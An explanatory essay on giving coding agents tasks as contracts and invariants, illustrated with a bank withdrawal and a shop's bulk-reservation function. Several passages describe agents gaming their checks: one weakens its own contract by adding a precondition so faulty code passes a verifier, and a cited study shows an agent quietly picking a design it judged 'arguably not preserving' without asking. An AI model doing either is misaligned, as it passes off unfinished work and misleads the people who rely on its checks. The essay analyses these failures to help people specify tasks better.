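# Specifying coding agents' tasks by the invariants they must preserve

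## Coding agents, task descriptions and program contracts

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits its files and runs commands in a loop until it judges its task done. People mostly give it a goal description, such as a bug report or a feature request, which states the result they want. They can also give it a contract, which states what must be true before a piece of code runs, what must be true when it returns, and what every operation must leave true. Contracts grew out of attempts in the 1960s to prove programs correct, and from the 1980s some programmers used them to document and check ordinary software.

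Contracts have been revived out of worry that an agent can reach its stated goal and still break something nobody thought to mention. A contract might help in two ways, which people often conflate. Stating a rule may change what the agent writes, and a test or a proof may catch the agent when it breaks the rule. Neither helps if the rule itself was wrong from the start.

### The agent's loop

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small open-source agent called Ark to show the parts of a coding agent. Its main loop is 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the program sends the language model the task, some standing instructions and a record of everything done so far. The model responds with one request: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a phrase, run the tests, or finish. The program carries out the request and adds the output to the record.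 A request to finish includes a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add, and ends the run. Ark saves its edit for the end, whereas most agents edit files as they go. If the model never asks to finish, the program stops after a fixed number of passes.

Production agents are much bigger, but their core is usually the same. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, found this simple cycle of action and observation in nine of them. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes a bug-fixing cycle in which the agent inspects code, proposes a patch, runs tests and revises, using the test runs as its main feedback.

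Two features of this loop matter for contracts. First, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes, the agent keeps going until it determines that the task is complete. Second, the agent learns about its mistakes mainly from tests. If no test checks a rule, breaking that rule produces no error message and the loop continues.

Builders of agents already work around some of this with written instructions. During Ark's development, the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a standing instruction to read every file before modifying it.

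### How people state the task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the field's standard form of task. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories, each pairing a real GitHub issue with the change that developers merged to resolve it. The model gets the issue text and the whole codebase and must return a patch. Graders then run tests, at least one of which failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. A median of 51 more tests check that earlier behaviour still works. The issues average 195 words and the codebases 438,000 lines. Newer benchmarks set harder and longer tasks, but pairing an issue with tests remains the usual arrangement in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026.

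Those 51 tests stand in for a requirement that the issue need not mention, that everything else keeps working, but they check only the behavior they cover. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) points to studies in which patches passed the benchmark's tests but failed the developers' broader ones.

Everyday requests contain even less detail. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines 4,782 agent sessions of software engineers working in JetBrains editors. In 50.9% of the sessions, the user sent only one message. In sessions with three or more messages, the opening message averaged 30.7 words, which is enough to state a goal but rarely enough to also list what must not change.

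### Precondition, postcondition, invariant

Here is a function that takes money out of an account, with all amounts in whole cents:

```
def withdraw(account, amount):
    account.balance -= amount
    account.history.append(-amount)
```

Its precondition, which must be true when someone calls it, is that the amount is greater than zero and no greater than the balance. Its postcondition, which must be true when it returns, is that the balance equals the old balance minus the amount and that the history has one new entry recording the withdrawal. The invariant belongs to the account as a whole. It is a condition on the program's state that every operation must leave true. Here, the balance must never be negative and must always equal the sum of the entries in the history. Deposits, transfers and refunds must preserve the invariant too, including any that an agent writes later. A contract can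 also carry a frame condition, which limits what an operation or an edit may change.

Between the second and third lines of `withdraw`, the invariant is false because the money has gone but the history doesn't record it yet. Meyer (1992) allows this in *Applying “Design by Contract”*. He requires an invariant to hold once an object exists and after each operation that outside callers can use, but not in between.

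Logicians write such claims as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. In words: if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at that point. For the line that changes the balance, with b standing for the starting balance:

{0 < amount ≤ balance and balance = b}  balance := balance − amount  {balance = b − amount and balance ≥ 0}

The rule for proving this works backwards from the condition that must hold after the code runs. It replaces the assigned variable, wherever it appears in that condition, with the expression the code assigns to it. Here, balance ≥ 0 becomes balance − amount ≥ 0, or amount ≤ balance. This substitution gives half of the precondition without anyone having to imagine the program running.

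The other half, that the amount must be greater than zero, does not. If someone calls `withdraw` with an amount of −500, the function makes a deposit. The balance rises by 500, the history gains a matching entry, and both the postcondition and the invariant hold. Only a person who knows what a withdrawal is would think to add "greater than zero", and no proof about the remaining clauses would reveal that it was missing.

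The words "and C finishes" also matter. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* includes a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, keeping a quotient q and a remainder r. Each pass of its loop preserves the invariant x = r + y × q. Hoare proves the result with no precondition, for any non-negative whole numbers, including when y is zero. The theorem holds in that case because the program loops forever and never returns a wrong answer. Hoare acknowledges that the notation describes results only if the program terminates, and that termination needs a separate argument.

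### From Hoare's logic to Design by Contract

Hoare's 1969 paper used the notation P{Q}R, with braces around the program; later writers moved them. Meyer's 2026 obituary of Hoare, *Celebrating Tony Hoare’s mark on computer science*, traces the idea behind the notation to a note by Alan Turing that introduced the term "assertion" and to Robert Floyd's 1967 paper, which attached assertions to positions in a program. Hoare turned this into a system of axioms and rules that a machine could apply to program text.

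Hoare observed in the 1969 paper that anyone modifying a program may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. A coding agent can therefore rewrite a subroutine completely, and the rest of the program will still work if the new version keeps the contract and the other code relied only on that contract.

Bertrand Meyer turned this logic into a method for working programmers. Meyer recalls improvising the contract metaphor during a talk to Hoare and two or three others in Oxford around 1984, to describe the relation between a piece of code and the code that calls it. Meyer's programming language Eiffel has a clause for each part of the contract: `require` for the precondition, `ensure` for the postcondition and `invariant` for the invariant of a class, the unit of code that defines a type of object.

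The metaphor adds a division of duties to the logic. Meyer's *Design by Contract* gives the example of a routine that inserts an element into a table of fixed capacity. The caller must not call the routine on a full table, so the routine doesn't have to handle that case. In return, the routine must store the new element under its key. A broken precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine, so whoever fixes the bug knows which of the two to edit.

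Meyer concluded from this that a condition belongs either in a routine's precondition or in an `if` inside the routine, but never in both, because redundant checks add complexity and complexity leads to more bugs. This contradicted textbooks, which recommended defensive programming, where every routine checks its inputs just in case.

### A contract as text, as a check and as a theorem

The same contract clause can serve three purposes, and most disagreements about contracts for agents arise because people have different purposes in mind.

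A contract can be text that someone reads. Eiffel came with a command that stripped a class down to its contracts and comments and printed the result as documentation. Hoare (2003) wrote in *Assertions* that strong enough assertions express everything programmers on either side of an interface need to know about the other side, even before the code exists. Coding agents can now read contracts too, but a contract in a prompt is an instruction like any other and works only as far as the model acts on it.

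Eiffel can evaluate a contract's clauses while the program runs and raise an exception when one is false, a practice now called runtime assertion checking. Meyer saw it mainly as a debugging aid, a way to compare what the software does with what its author thinks it does. Such a check works without the agent's cooperation, but it detects only violations that occur on inputs somebody tries.

A contract can also be used for proof. A tool called a verifier tries to prove that code meets its contract. It covers every permitted input at once, including those no tester would think of, but only for the clauses as written. If the contract for `withdraw` omits "greater than zero", the verifier will approve the function.

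### Why the idea has come back

For decades few programmers bothered with any of this because it cost too much. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had formally verified by 2009. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle, or about half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, Kleppmann writes, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them.

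Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would overturn that calculation and bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models were becoming good at writing proof scripts, and their fabrications do little harm there because a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the agent has to try again. AI-generated code also increases the demand for proofs, since people would otherwise have to review it all by hand. Hoare had forecast in 1969 that the rising cost of errors would eventually make proving programs worthwhile, whereas Kleppmann expects the falling cost of proofs to do so. A human specialist still had to guide the process at the time. Kleppmann expected that, once this changed, it would still be hard to know whether the properties proved were the ones people cared about.

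*Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering* (Meyer, 2026), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. Meyer objects to the word "just" in the promise that people will just state what they need and AI will write the code. Stating what one needs is requirements engineering, which Meyer considers one of the hardest parts of software engineering. Human teams can work from incomplete and slightly wrong requirements because programmers fill the gaps with common sense. Such requirements may no longer be good enough when a tool generates the code from them.

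Meyer's other complaint is that generated software is only probably correct. It often looks right but is not, and Meyer thinks a small error rate matters more in software than in translation or medicine because errors accumulate across a system. A translation tool that is usually right is still useful, and a medical tool that errs less often than the best doctors is an improvement. To address the errors in generated software, Meyer proposes combining AI with formal verification.

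The arithmetic behind that last step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that modules fail independently. On that assumption, if each of 100 modules works with probability 0.99, the whole works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Sepulveda-Jimenez, in a reply that endorses Meyer's general direction, objects that modules do not fail independently, so the calculation does not describe real systems. In the same reply, Sepulveda-Jimenez rejects Meyer's view that "almost correct" software is useless, saying that much software runs in that state. But correlated failures are also a problem for contracts. If related models write both the code and the contract, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the check will pass. Sepulveda-Jimenez treats that as the open problem, and it seems more serious for contracts than the compounding calculation.

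Practitioners arrived at something similar without the formal logic. In spec-driven development, they write a specification before any code and treat it as the reference for both humans and agents, though *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* notes that the definition is still in flux. These specifications are mostly prose and few are contracts in Meyer's sense, but the motive is much the same. *Make all your tokens and your brainwork count*, a 2026 newsletter piece, observes that an agent's loop runs until some condition is satisfied, and that coming up with the condition is among the hardest parts of the work.

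### The case for a loose goal

Many experienced engineers think this is mostly wasted effort. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, reported in October 2025 leaving almost all coding to agents, and dismissed other people's elaborate processes as "charades", in a passage reproduced in Conffab's *Just Talk To It* (2025). Willison (2025) noted from the same post that Steinberger ran three to eight agents at once. Phoenix (2026), who belongs to the opposite camp, describes the method in *The Two Camps of Agentic Coding* as a sentence or two plus a screenshot, then iteration, and concedes that it works.

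It can be reasonable to skip the specification. If an attempt takes a few minutes of machine time, little is lost by discarding a wrong one, and the person asking often does not know what they want until they see it. Garner (2026), in *On co-specs and tri-checks*, reports the objection that you learn what you are building only by building it, and agrees with both that objection and the people who write specifications. Brooker (2026), who works on Amazon's specification-based tool Kiro, answers in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* that a specification can change along with the software and need not be fixed at the start. That meets part of the objection, but somebody still has to write and maintain the specification.

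The usual reply is that correction takes work too. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026), an essay also published by O'Reilly, lists the steps that follow a quickly written prompt: review the output, clarify the intent, ask for changes, rerun the tests, and find the next gap. A person has to judge the result every time, whereas a written test checks the same condition on every run. The essay is an opinion piece and provides no measurements.

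Slinko and colleagues gave four models each of 700 benchmark tasks, either whole or split into up to three successive messages. Splitting roughly doubled the agents' cost, with no stable change in how many tasks they solved, though the paper describes the success rates as directional only. The evidence is also indirect, since the split messages together contained every original requirement and nobody was correcting anything. The comparison leaves out the time people spend writing a full description, which is what Steinberger's side most wants to avoid.

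The loose method depends above all on someone noticing the mistake. Mistakes in a screen layout are easy to notice, but a missing history entry in `withdraw` may go unnoticed, and so uncorrected, until an audit. The method also needs that person to stay involved, and practice has been moving away from this. By June 2026, according to *Harness Engineering*, Steinberger was telling people to stop prompting agents and to design loops that prompt them instead, and other writers soon added verifiers and stop rules to such loops. The O'Reilly essay recommends the least specification for exploratory work, where too much can remove the flexibility that makes an agent useful. Even there, it advises stating what must be true and what must not happen, and leaving the outcome open.

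## What a contract rules out and a goal description does not

An agent could edit a repository in an enormous number of ways, and the task description determines which of the resulting programs count as doing the task. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a text for a programming course, defines a specification as a predicate on implementations, which each implementation either satisfies or does not. A specification therefore defines a set of acceptable programs, and one specification is stronger than another if its set lies strictly inside the other's.

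Let G be the set of edited programs that meet the goal, I the set that preserve the invariants, and F the set that satisfy the frame condition. Adding the invariants to the goal leaves G ∩ I, and adding the frame condition leaves G ∩ I ∩ F. Each addition can remove programs but never add any. Someone who specifies only the goal has implicitly accepted every program in G, including ones they would reject at a glance.

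A goal description often allows many more programs than its wording suggests. Lecture slides from the University of Washington include the specification "returns an integer ≥ its argument". A function that always returns the largest integer the language can store satisfies it. When the request is in ordinary English, it is also unclear which programs satisfy it. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that the model then has to guess what the developer meant.

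A contract determines which programs are acceptable, but it doesn't predict which one an agent will produce. Two contracts that admit the same programs specify logically the same task, however they are presented. Yet in *SpecPath* (2026), in more than a third of the cases where agents succeeded with a directly stated contract, they also failed at least once when they received the same requirements through a different history. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

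### A shop with ten units

A shop has 10 units of an item and has reserved 7 of them for customers. Its code already handles single reservations:

```
def reserve(item, quantity):
    if quantity > item.total - item.reserved:
        return False
    item.reserved += quantity
    return True
```

Someone asks a coding agent to let customers reserve several lots of an item in one request. The agent adds this:

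```
def reserve_bulk(item, lots):
    free = item.total - item.reserved
    for lot in lots:
        if lot > free:
            return False
    item.reserved += sum(lots)
    return True
```

A customer requests two lots of 2 units each. The function checks each lot separately against the 3 free units, accepts both, and reserves 4, so the shop has now promised 11 units when it has only 10.

The obvious tests miss this fault, which appears only when each lot fits on its own but the lots don't fit together. The function correctly accepts a request for lots of 1 and 2 and refuses a single lot of 4.

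Here is the task as a goal plus a contract, where `old` marks a value from just before the call. The precondition is that `lots` is not empty and every lot is a positive whole number.

```
goal:           if sum(lots) <= total - reserved at the call,
                the function returns True
invariant:      reserved <= total
postcondition:  returns True  and reserved = old(reserved) + sum(lots), or
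                returns False and reserved = old(reserved)
frame:          the call changes item.reserved and nothing else
```

The postcondition requires the function to reserve all the lots or change nothing. Each of the four wrong edits below breaks exactly one clause, so omitting any clause would allow one of these edits.

| Wrong edit | Result of requesting 2 and 2 | The clause it breaks |
|---|---|---|
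| Check each lot separately, then add them all | 11 of 10 reserved, returns True | Invariant |
| Call `reserve` for each lot and stop at the first refusal | 9 of 10 reserved, returns False | Postcondition |
| Raise `total` whenever stock runs short | 11 of 11 reserved, returns True | Frame condition |
| Refuse every bulk request | 7 of 10 reserved, returns False | Goal |

Calling `reserve` for each lot leaves 2 units set aside for a customer who has just been told that the request failed, even though it reuses working code and never oversells. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2015), an earlier version of the course text, criticises a list-joining function for the same flaw. If the function meets an empty element partway through, it stops with an error, and the caller has to work out which elements the function had already added.

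Raising `total` is the hardest of the four to spot from the numbers alone. The reservations add up and stay within the total, but one of the 11 units does not exist.

Stating the invariant also helps the agent find the right check. Hoare's rule of working backwards applies here as it did to `withdraw`. For reserved ≤ total to hold after the code adds sum(lots), reserved + sum(lots) ≤ total must hold before, which means the lots together must fit into the free stock. The agent's version doesn't check this.

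A stricter postcondition could make the invariant redundant for this function. If `reserve_bulk` returns True exactly when the combined lots fit, adds them correctly and leaves `total` unchanged, then reserved ≤ total follows. The invariant is still worth stating separately because it also applies to restocking, transfers and any function added later.

### Why the invariants need a goal

An agent that changes nothing satisfies I and F if the invariants already held. For example, the unedited shop never oversells through a bulk request because it does not accept bulk requests.

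Lamport's *Liveness* gives the classic example from concurrent programming of an invariant that a program can satisfy by doing nothing. Mutual exclusion requires that two processes are never in their critical sections (the code that uses a shared resource) at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this trivially. Lamport classes invariants as safety properties, which means that some finite part of a run is enough to show any violation, and a program that does nothing never commits one.

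The goal and the rules about preservation therefore have to be graded together. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, build this into a benchmark in which coding agents create and modify other agents. For the ten tasks that modify an existing product, they define success as

μ = μ_new ∧ μ_reg

where μ_new stands for the new behaviour that the task requests and μ_reg for the preservation of everything the product already did. They multiply the result by a gate that is either 0 or 1, and an agent whose changes stray outside the authorised part of the code gets 0. An untouched repository fails on μ_new, and a working feature that breaks an old one fails on μ_reg.

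An agent that writes its own contract can do very little in a less obvious way, by making the contract easier to satisfy. Suppose it adds a precondition to `reserve_bulk` that the lots must fit into the free stock together. The faulty version now satisfies every clause, so a verifier would approve it. Under Meyer's division of duties, the request for 2 and 2 has become the caller's mistake. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that restricting the permitted inputs to an easy case can omit the behaviour someone requested. A model can get a similar result by writing a postcondition that covers only part of what the function should do.

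### Stating that everything else stays the same

"Nothing else changes" was surprisingly hard to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the difficulty to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were trying to describe actions to a reasoning program. Suppose one formula states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving it gives it the new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The formulas imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

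The direct fix is to add a statement, which logicians call a frame axiom, for each property that an action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements. A shop program with 20 operations and 50 stored fields would need nearly 1,000, and each new field would require as many as 20 more.

Specifications of ordinary procedures had the same problem. In *"And Nothing Else Changes"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter give examples of preconditions and postconditions that become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They trace this to the lack of a way to say that a procedure changes only what its specification explicitly allows.

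A contract can rule out unwanted changes with a "modifies" clause, which lists the objects that an operation may change. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) uses this notation. Every object that existed before the call and is not on the list must have the same value afterwards. If there is no list, no existing object may change. Each operation therefore needs only one short list, and adding a field requires no new statements. A contract can require that everything else stay the same, whereas a reasoning program needs a justification for assuming it.

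The list has to be specific enough, though. Liskov and Wing's main example is a bag that holds a limited number of integers and whose `put` operation may modify the bag. That permission covers the bag's capacity as well as its contents, so the postcondition also requires the capacity to stay the same. Without that requirement, `put` could change the capacity and still meet its contract. Similarly, a frame condition for `reserve_bulk` that permitted changes to `item`, and not just to `item.reserved`, would allow it to raise `total`.

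Permission to change something also does not determine the result. An exercise in the University of Washington's *Quiz Section 5* (2026) compares possible contracts for a function that joins two lists. One contract permits changes to the first list without specifying them, so a caller can't tell what the list will contain afterwards. Another adds the effect `first = first_0 ++ second`, where `first_0` is the list's value before the call and `++` joins lists.

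Postconditions need such references to old values whenever an operation updates something. If the postcondition for a successful bulk reservation required only that `reserved` be at least `sum(lots)`, a function could satisfy it by setting `reserved` to 4, wiping out the 7 units that other customers had already reserved. Replacing `sum(lots)` with `old(reserved) + sum(lots)` rules this out.

For a coding agent, a frame condition can apply to the running program or to the edit itself. The clause above limits what a call to `reserve_bulk` may change in memory. A frame condition on the edit might let the agent add one function to one file but change no other lines, which is easy to enforce by comparing the old and new files. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. An agent can stay inside its permitted file and still write code that raises `total`, or it can reorganise ten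 files without changing the program's behaviour.

A frame condition can also be too tight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but a spoon resting in the cup moves too. Changes in software often have similar side effects. If the shop stores the number of free units separately so that its web page loads faster, `reserve_bulk` must update that number too, but a strict reading of "nothing else changes" would forbid the update.

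### Whether an edit respects its callers

Adding a feature often means changing functions that other code already calls. Liskov and Wing worked out when one kind of object can safely stand in for another, and their rule also serves as a test for edits. They required that any property a programmer can prove about objects of the original type must also hold for objects of the replacement type. For each operation, this gives two conditions:

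old precondition ⇒ new precondition

new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

A replacement may therefore weaken the precondition, accepting every call the old version accepted and perhaps more. It may also strengthen the postcondition, guaranteeing everything the old version did and perhaps more. Strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition is unsafe. MIT's text applies the same rule to changing a function's specification, and notes that the new postcondition has to be as strong as the old one only for inputs the old version accepted, since no existing caller could rely on the results for other inputs.

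The contract of `reserve` requires callers to pass a positive quantity. The function must return True if there is enough stock, or return False and change nothing if there is not. If an agent makes it accept a quantity of zero and do nothing, the agent has weakened the precondition, which harms no callers. But suppose the agent then writes a correct `reserve_bulk` that checks the total against stock before calling `reserve` for each lot. The check inside `reserve` looks redundant, and Meyer advised against checking the same condition twice, so the agent deletes it and adds a note that callers must check the stock first. That strengthens the precondition. The checkout page relies on getting False when stock is short, so it will now oversell even though its own code hasn't changed.

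Edits that make a function more tolerant can fail the test too. MIT's text has a search function that requires the value to be in the list and returns the lowest position where it occurs. A second version accepts any list and returns −1 if the value is missing, but it may return any matching position, so a caller that needs the first match can break. The second version's precondition and postcondition are both weaker, so neither specification is stronger than the other.

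A compiler catches only a small part of this. Stacks and queues can both have a `put` that adds an element and a `get` that removes one, with identical types. The type rules would let either replace the other, although a stack returns the newest element and a queue the oldest. Liskov and Wing note that a compiler could check their rules about types and exceptions (the errors an operation can signal). Under the exception rule, a replacement must not signal any exception that the original did not, since callers would not be ready for it. The agent would break this rule if it changed `reserve` to raise an exception when stock is short instead of returning False.

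New functions such as `reserve_bulk` need checking too, even though no existing code calls them. Liskov and Wing point out that when several parts of a program share an object, a new operation can change it in ways that affect code written for the old operations. Their rule therefore also requires the replacement to preserve the invariants of the original.

It must also preserve what they call history properties, which compare an earlier state with a later one. Their examples are a bag whose capacity never changes and a set that only grows. In a shop, an agent could make room for a large order by silently cancelling an older reservation. The invariant would still hold, because reserved would never exceed total. Preventing that edit requires a history property, such as that a confirmed reservation stays until the customer cancels it or collects the goods.

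The rule compares contracts, but most functions in real repositories don't have a written one. Wayne, a software writer, gives a practical version for inherited classes: the replacement should pass all of the original's black-box tests, which check only inputs and outputs. This is much easier to apply, and SWE-bench uses tests of old behaviour in much the same way to check edits. But if no test for `reserve` requests too many units, the tests will pass even when the check is missing.

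### Rules about state and rules about code

Developers also have structural requirements, which don't concern the program's state. For example, they may want all database access to go through one module, no new libraries to be added, or a public function to keep its name and parameters. Two programs that behave identically either both keep a state invariant or both break it, but one can meet a structural requirement while the other breaks it.

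Suppose the shop's rule is that only the stock module may write to the stock table. The agent's `reserve_bulk` checks the sum correctly but then updates the table directly. Customers see the right result, and every test of behaviour passes. But if someone later adds a rule about damaged units to the stock module, bulk requests will bypass it.

Structural requirements are usually easier to check, since a tool can search the source code for forbidden imports or compare function signatures without running anything. Checking a state invariant requires test runs or a proof. When Wang and colleagues write a task, they state several structural rules separately from the goal. An interface contract specifies how someone launches the program and which files it must deliver, and a list of constraints limits what the agent may edit, install or invoke.

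The state invariant may also depend on a structural one. To show that a bag never exceeds its capacity, Liskov and Wing show that each operation that creates a bag establishes the invariant and that every other operation preserves it. This works because, in their model, only an object's own operations can change it. If any file in the shop's repository can assign to `item.reserved`, checking `reserve` and `reserve_bulk` proves very little. With a rule that only the stock module may assign to it, only that module needs checking. An agent told only the state invariant can preserve it in the current change but make it much harder to maintain later.

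### Concurrency, speed and usability

Suppose the agent fixes `reserve_bulk` so that it compares the sum with the free stock. Two customers then each request a single lot of 2 at the same time. Both calls read 3 free units before either records its reservation, both checks pass, and the shop has once again reserved 11 units. Each call would have been correct alone. Liskov and Wing's account doesn't cover this case because they assume each step runs to completion without interference.

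The requirement is still that reserved must not exceed total, but the invariant needed to show that the code meets it is longer. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) explains that invariants for concurrent programs can depend on the point each process has reached in its code as well as on the values of variables. For the shop, such an invariant might be that the reserved units, plus the units in every request that has passed its check but not yet added them, never exceed the total. Few people would think to put that in a task description. Programmers more often require the check and the update to happen in one database transaction, which is a rule about the code.

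Speed is hard to express as an invariant for a different reason. Carnegie Mellon University's *Designing Interface Specifications* (2026), a set of lecture slides, separates functional specifications from specifications of quality attributes. A team can require bulk requests to finish within 200 milliseconds and measure whether they do. But the result depends on the machine and how busy it is, so the requirement is a claim about many runs, not about the program's state after an operation. Usability is even harder to express, because no expression over `total` and `reserved` captures whether a customer can understand why the shop refused a request.

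### What no contract lists

A version of `reserve_bulk` could satisfy every clause above and still write each customer's home address to a public log file. The frame condition prevents this only if its author counted log files as part of the state. Someone could add a clause about logs and another about emails, but there would always be side effects nobody had thought of.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem of negative side effects with a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but it may not be feasible to list everything else in the room that the robot could damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight,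 so even a tiny gain on the task can justify major damage elsewhere. The paper notes that this problem resembles the frame problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests several general remedies and finds problems with most of them. The simplest is to penalise any change from the environment's starting state, but a robot penalised this way would also resist changes that people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

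In software, the baseline is clear because version control records exactly what the repository looked like before the edit and who changed what. Measuring the size of a change is still a problem, because counting changed lines makes renaming a variable across forty files look like a much larger intervention than raising `total`.

Another of their proposals is to keep the agent out of positions where it could easily do damage, just as one would keep a bucket of water away from electronics. They consider penalising empowerment, a mathematical measure of the agent's control over its environment, but by that measure a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit. Limiting a coding agent's access is cruder but works better. An agent without credentials for the live shop database cannot corrupt it, even if its contract omits a rule against doing so.

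They also suggest having agents work out what other people want, and learning a side-effect penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Another idea is to leave the agent uncertain about its reward and have it presume that unplanned changes are bad. A frame condition applies a blunt version of that presumption, without the probabilities. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that inverse reward design, a later method that treats the stated reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree. But Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider gaps in any agent's model of a complex setting inevitable (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, 2020).

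*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from law and economics. Economists call a contract that covers every action in every possible situation a complete contingent contract, and they have long recognised that people routinely cannot write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems are routinely, and largely unavoidably, incomplete for much the same reasons.

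Several of their reasons carry over to code:

- People can't think of every situation. Nobody pictured two lots that fit separately and not together.
- Working out and writing terms takes effort, so people stop when the next clause seems not worth it.
- A court can't enforce a term about something it cannot observe or verify, and a test can't enforce "the message is clear".
- People sometimes leave terms open on purpose because they expect to know more later. The defenders of loose goals make this argument about software.

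Human contracts work even though they don't cover every situation. If someone pays a worker for each box moved and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract never mentioned vases. Law and custom supply implied terms, and the worker expects a penalty for ignoring them, such as lost pay, a bad reputation or guilt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can recognize and predict what a community would judge to be wrong, and that penalize such actions when choosing what to do. They don't want designers to install a fixed list of norms, because they think writing one is as impossible as writing a complete contract. What counts as wrong also depends on the situation, and people wouldn't mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed.

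The robots in both papers start with no information about vases. A coding agent built on a language model was trained on a great deal of text about shops and overselling, and it can also read the repository, where `reserve` already rejects requests that exceed the stock. A capable agent may well infer that bulk requests exceeding the stock should be rejected too. This information, which the box-moving robot lacks, is much of the reason that one-sentence requests work as often as they do.

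An agent can misjudge what people will tolerate. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was extending a Python library under a stated requirement. The agent considered a design that met the requirement, then chose another that it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It could have asked whether the second design was acceptable, but it decided for itself, and the result failed two of 69 tests.

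Contract theory also contains an argument against stating everything that can be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some parts can be measured. Paying teachers by their students' test scores pulls effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to score, so a fixed salary may give better results. By analogy, an agent that works until a list of checks passes may neglect anything not on the list.

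The analogy is weaker for a clause in a prompt because the clause is not a reward, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer economic theory here, not experiments on AI systems. The analogy also depends on what the measure leaves out. Test scores measure only part of education, whereas reserved ≤ total is exactly what the shop needs to be true, so omitting it from the prompt to protect the agent's attention to other things would do more harm than good.

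## Writing contracts that say enough

The shop's rule, reserved ≤ total, fits on one line, but somebody had to think of it. Most functions have no written contract, and a draft contract can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one.

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, show both mistakes on a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The full postcondition requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. If the contract also requires the result to be non-negative, it rejects −2, the right answer for the list −5, −2, −10. If it leaves out the requirement that the result is in the list, it accepts 20 for the list 5, 2, 10.

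Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, define the matching virtues. Let f be the function the author intends and V the set of inputs it should handle. A contract with precondition Pre and postcondition Post is sound if, for every input x,

Pre(x) ⇒ x ∈ V and Post(x, f(x))

It is complete if, for every program p that gives a wrong result somewhere in V, there is an input x with

Pre(x) and not Post(x, p(x))

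A contract is sound if every program that breaks it has a bug, and complete if every buggy program breaks it on some input. A contract is vacuous if it is so weak that buggy programs can satisfy it. The extreme case is the postcondition `true`, which every program satisfies.

An overly strict postcondition rejects correct programs, while an overly strict precondition lets wrong ones pass, as happened when the agent restricted `reserve_bulk` to lots that fit together. A precondition that is too loose causes false alarms about inputs the function was never supposed to handle.

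### Contracts that people write

The main evidence on how programmers use contracts predates coding agents. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 7,700 revisions of 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. It covered only projects that already used contracts, and these were rare. Of 44 projects that officially used JML, a contract notation for Java, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. In two thirds of the 21 projects, at least a third of the routines had a precondition or a postcondition.

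Most of those clauses were simple. In nearly all the C# and Java projects, at least 80% of preconditions included a check that a value was not null. Preconditions and postconditions almost never constrained every element of a collection. C# programmers hardly ever used `old`, and Java programmers used it in at most 3% of postconditions, although the figure reached 39% in some Eiffel projects. Programmers need `old` to write the clause that prohibits `reserve_bulk` from overwriting the 7 units other customers have reserved.

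Estler and colleagues also asked whether contracts go stale. For each revision, they recorded whether any routine's code changed together with its contract, and whether any routine's code changed while its contract stayed the same. The second was far more common, even when they excluded routines with no contract. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a contract to outlast an agent's rewrites.

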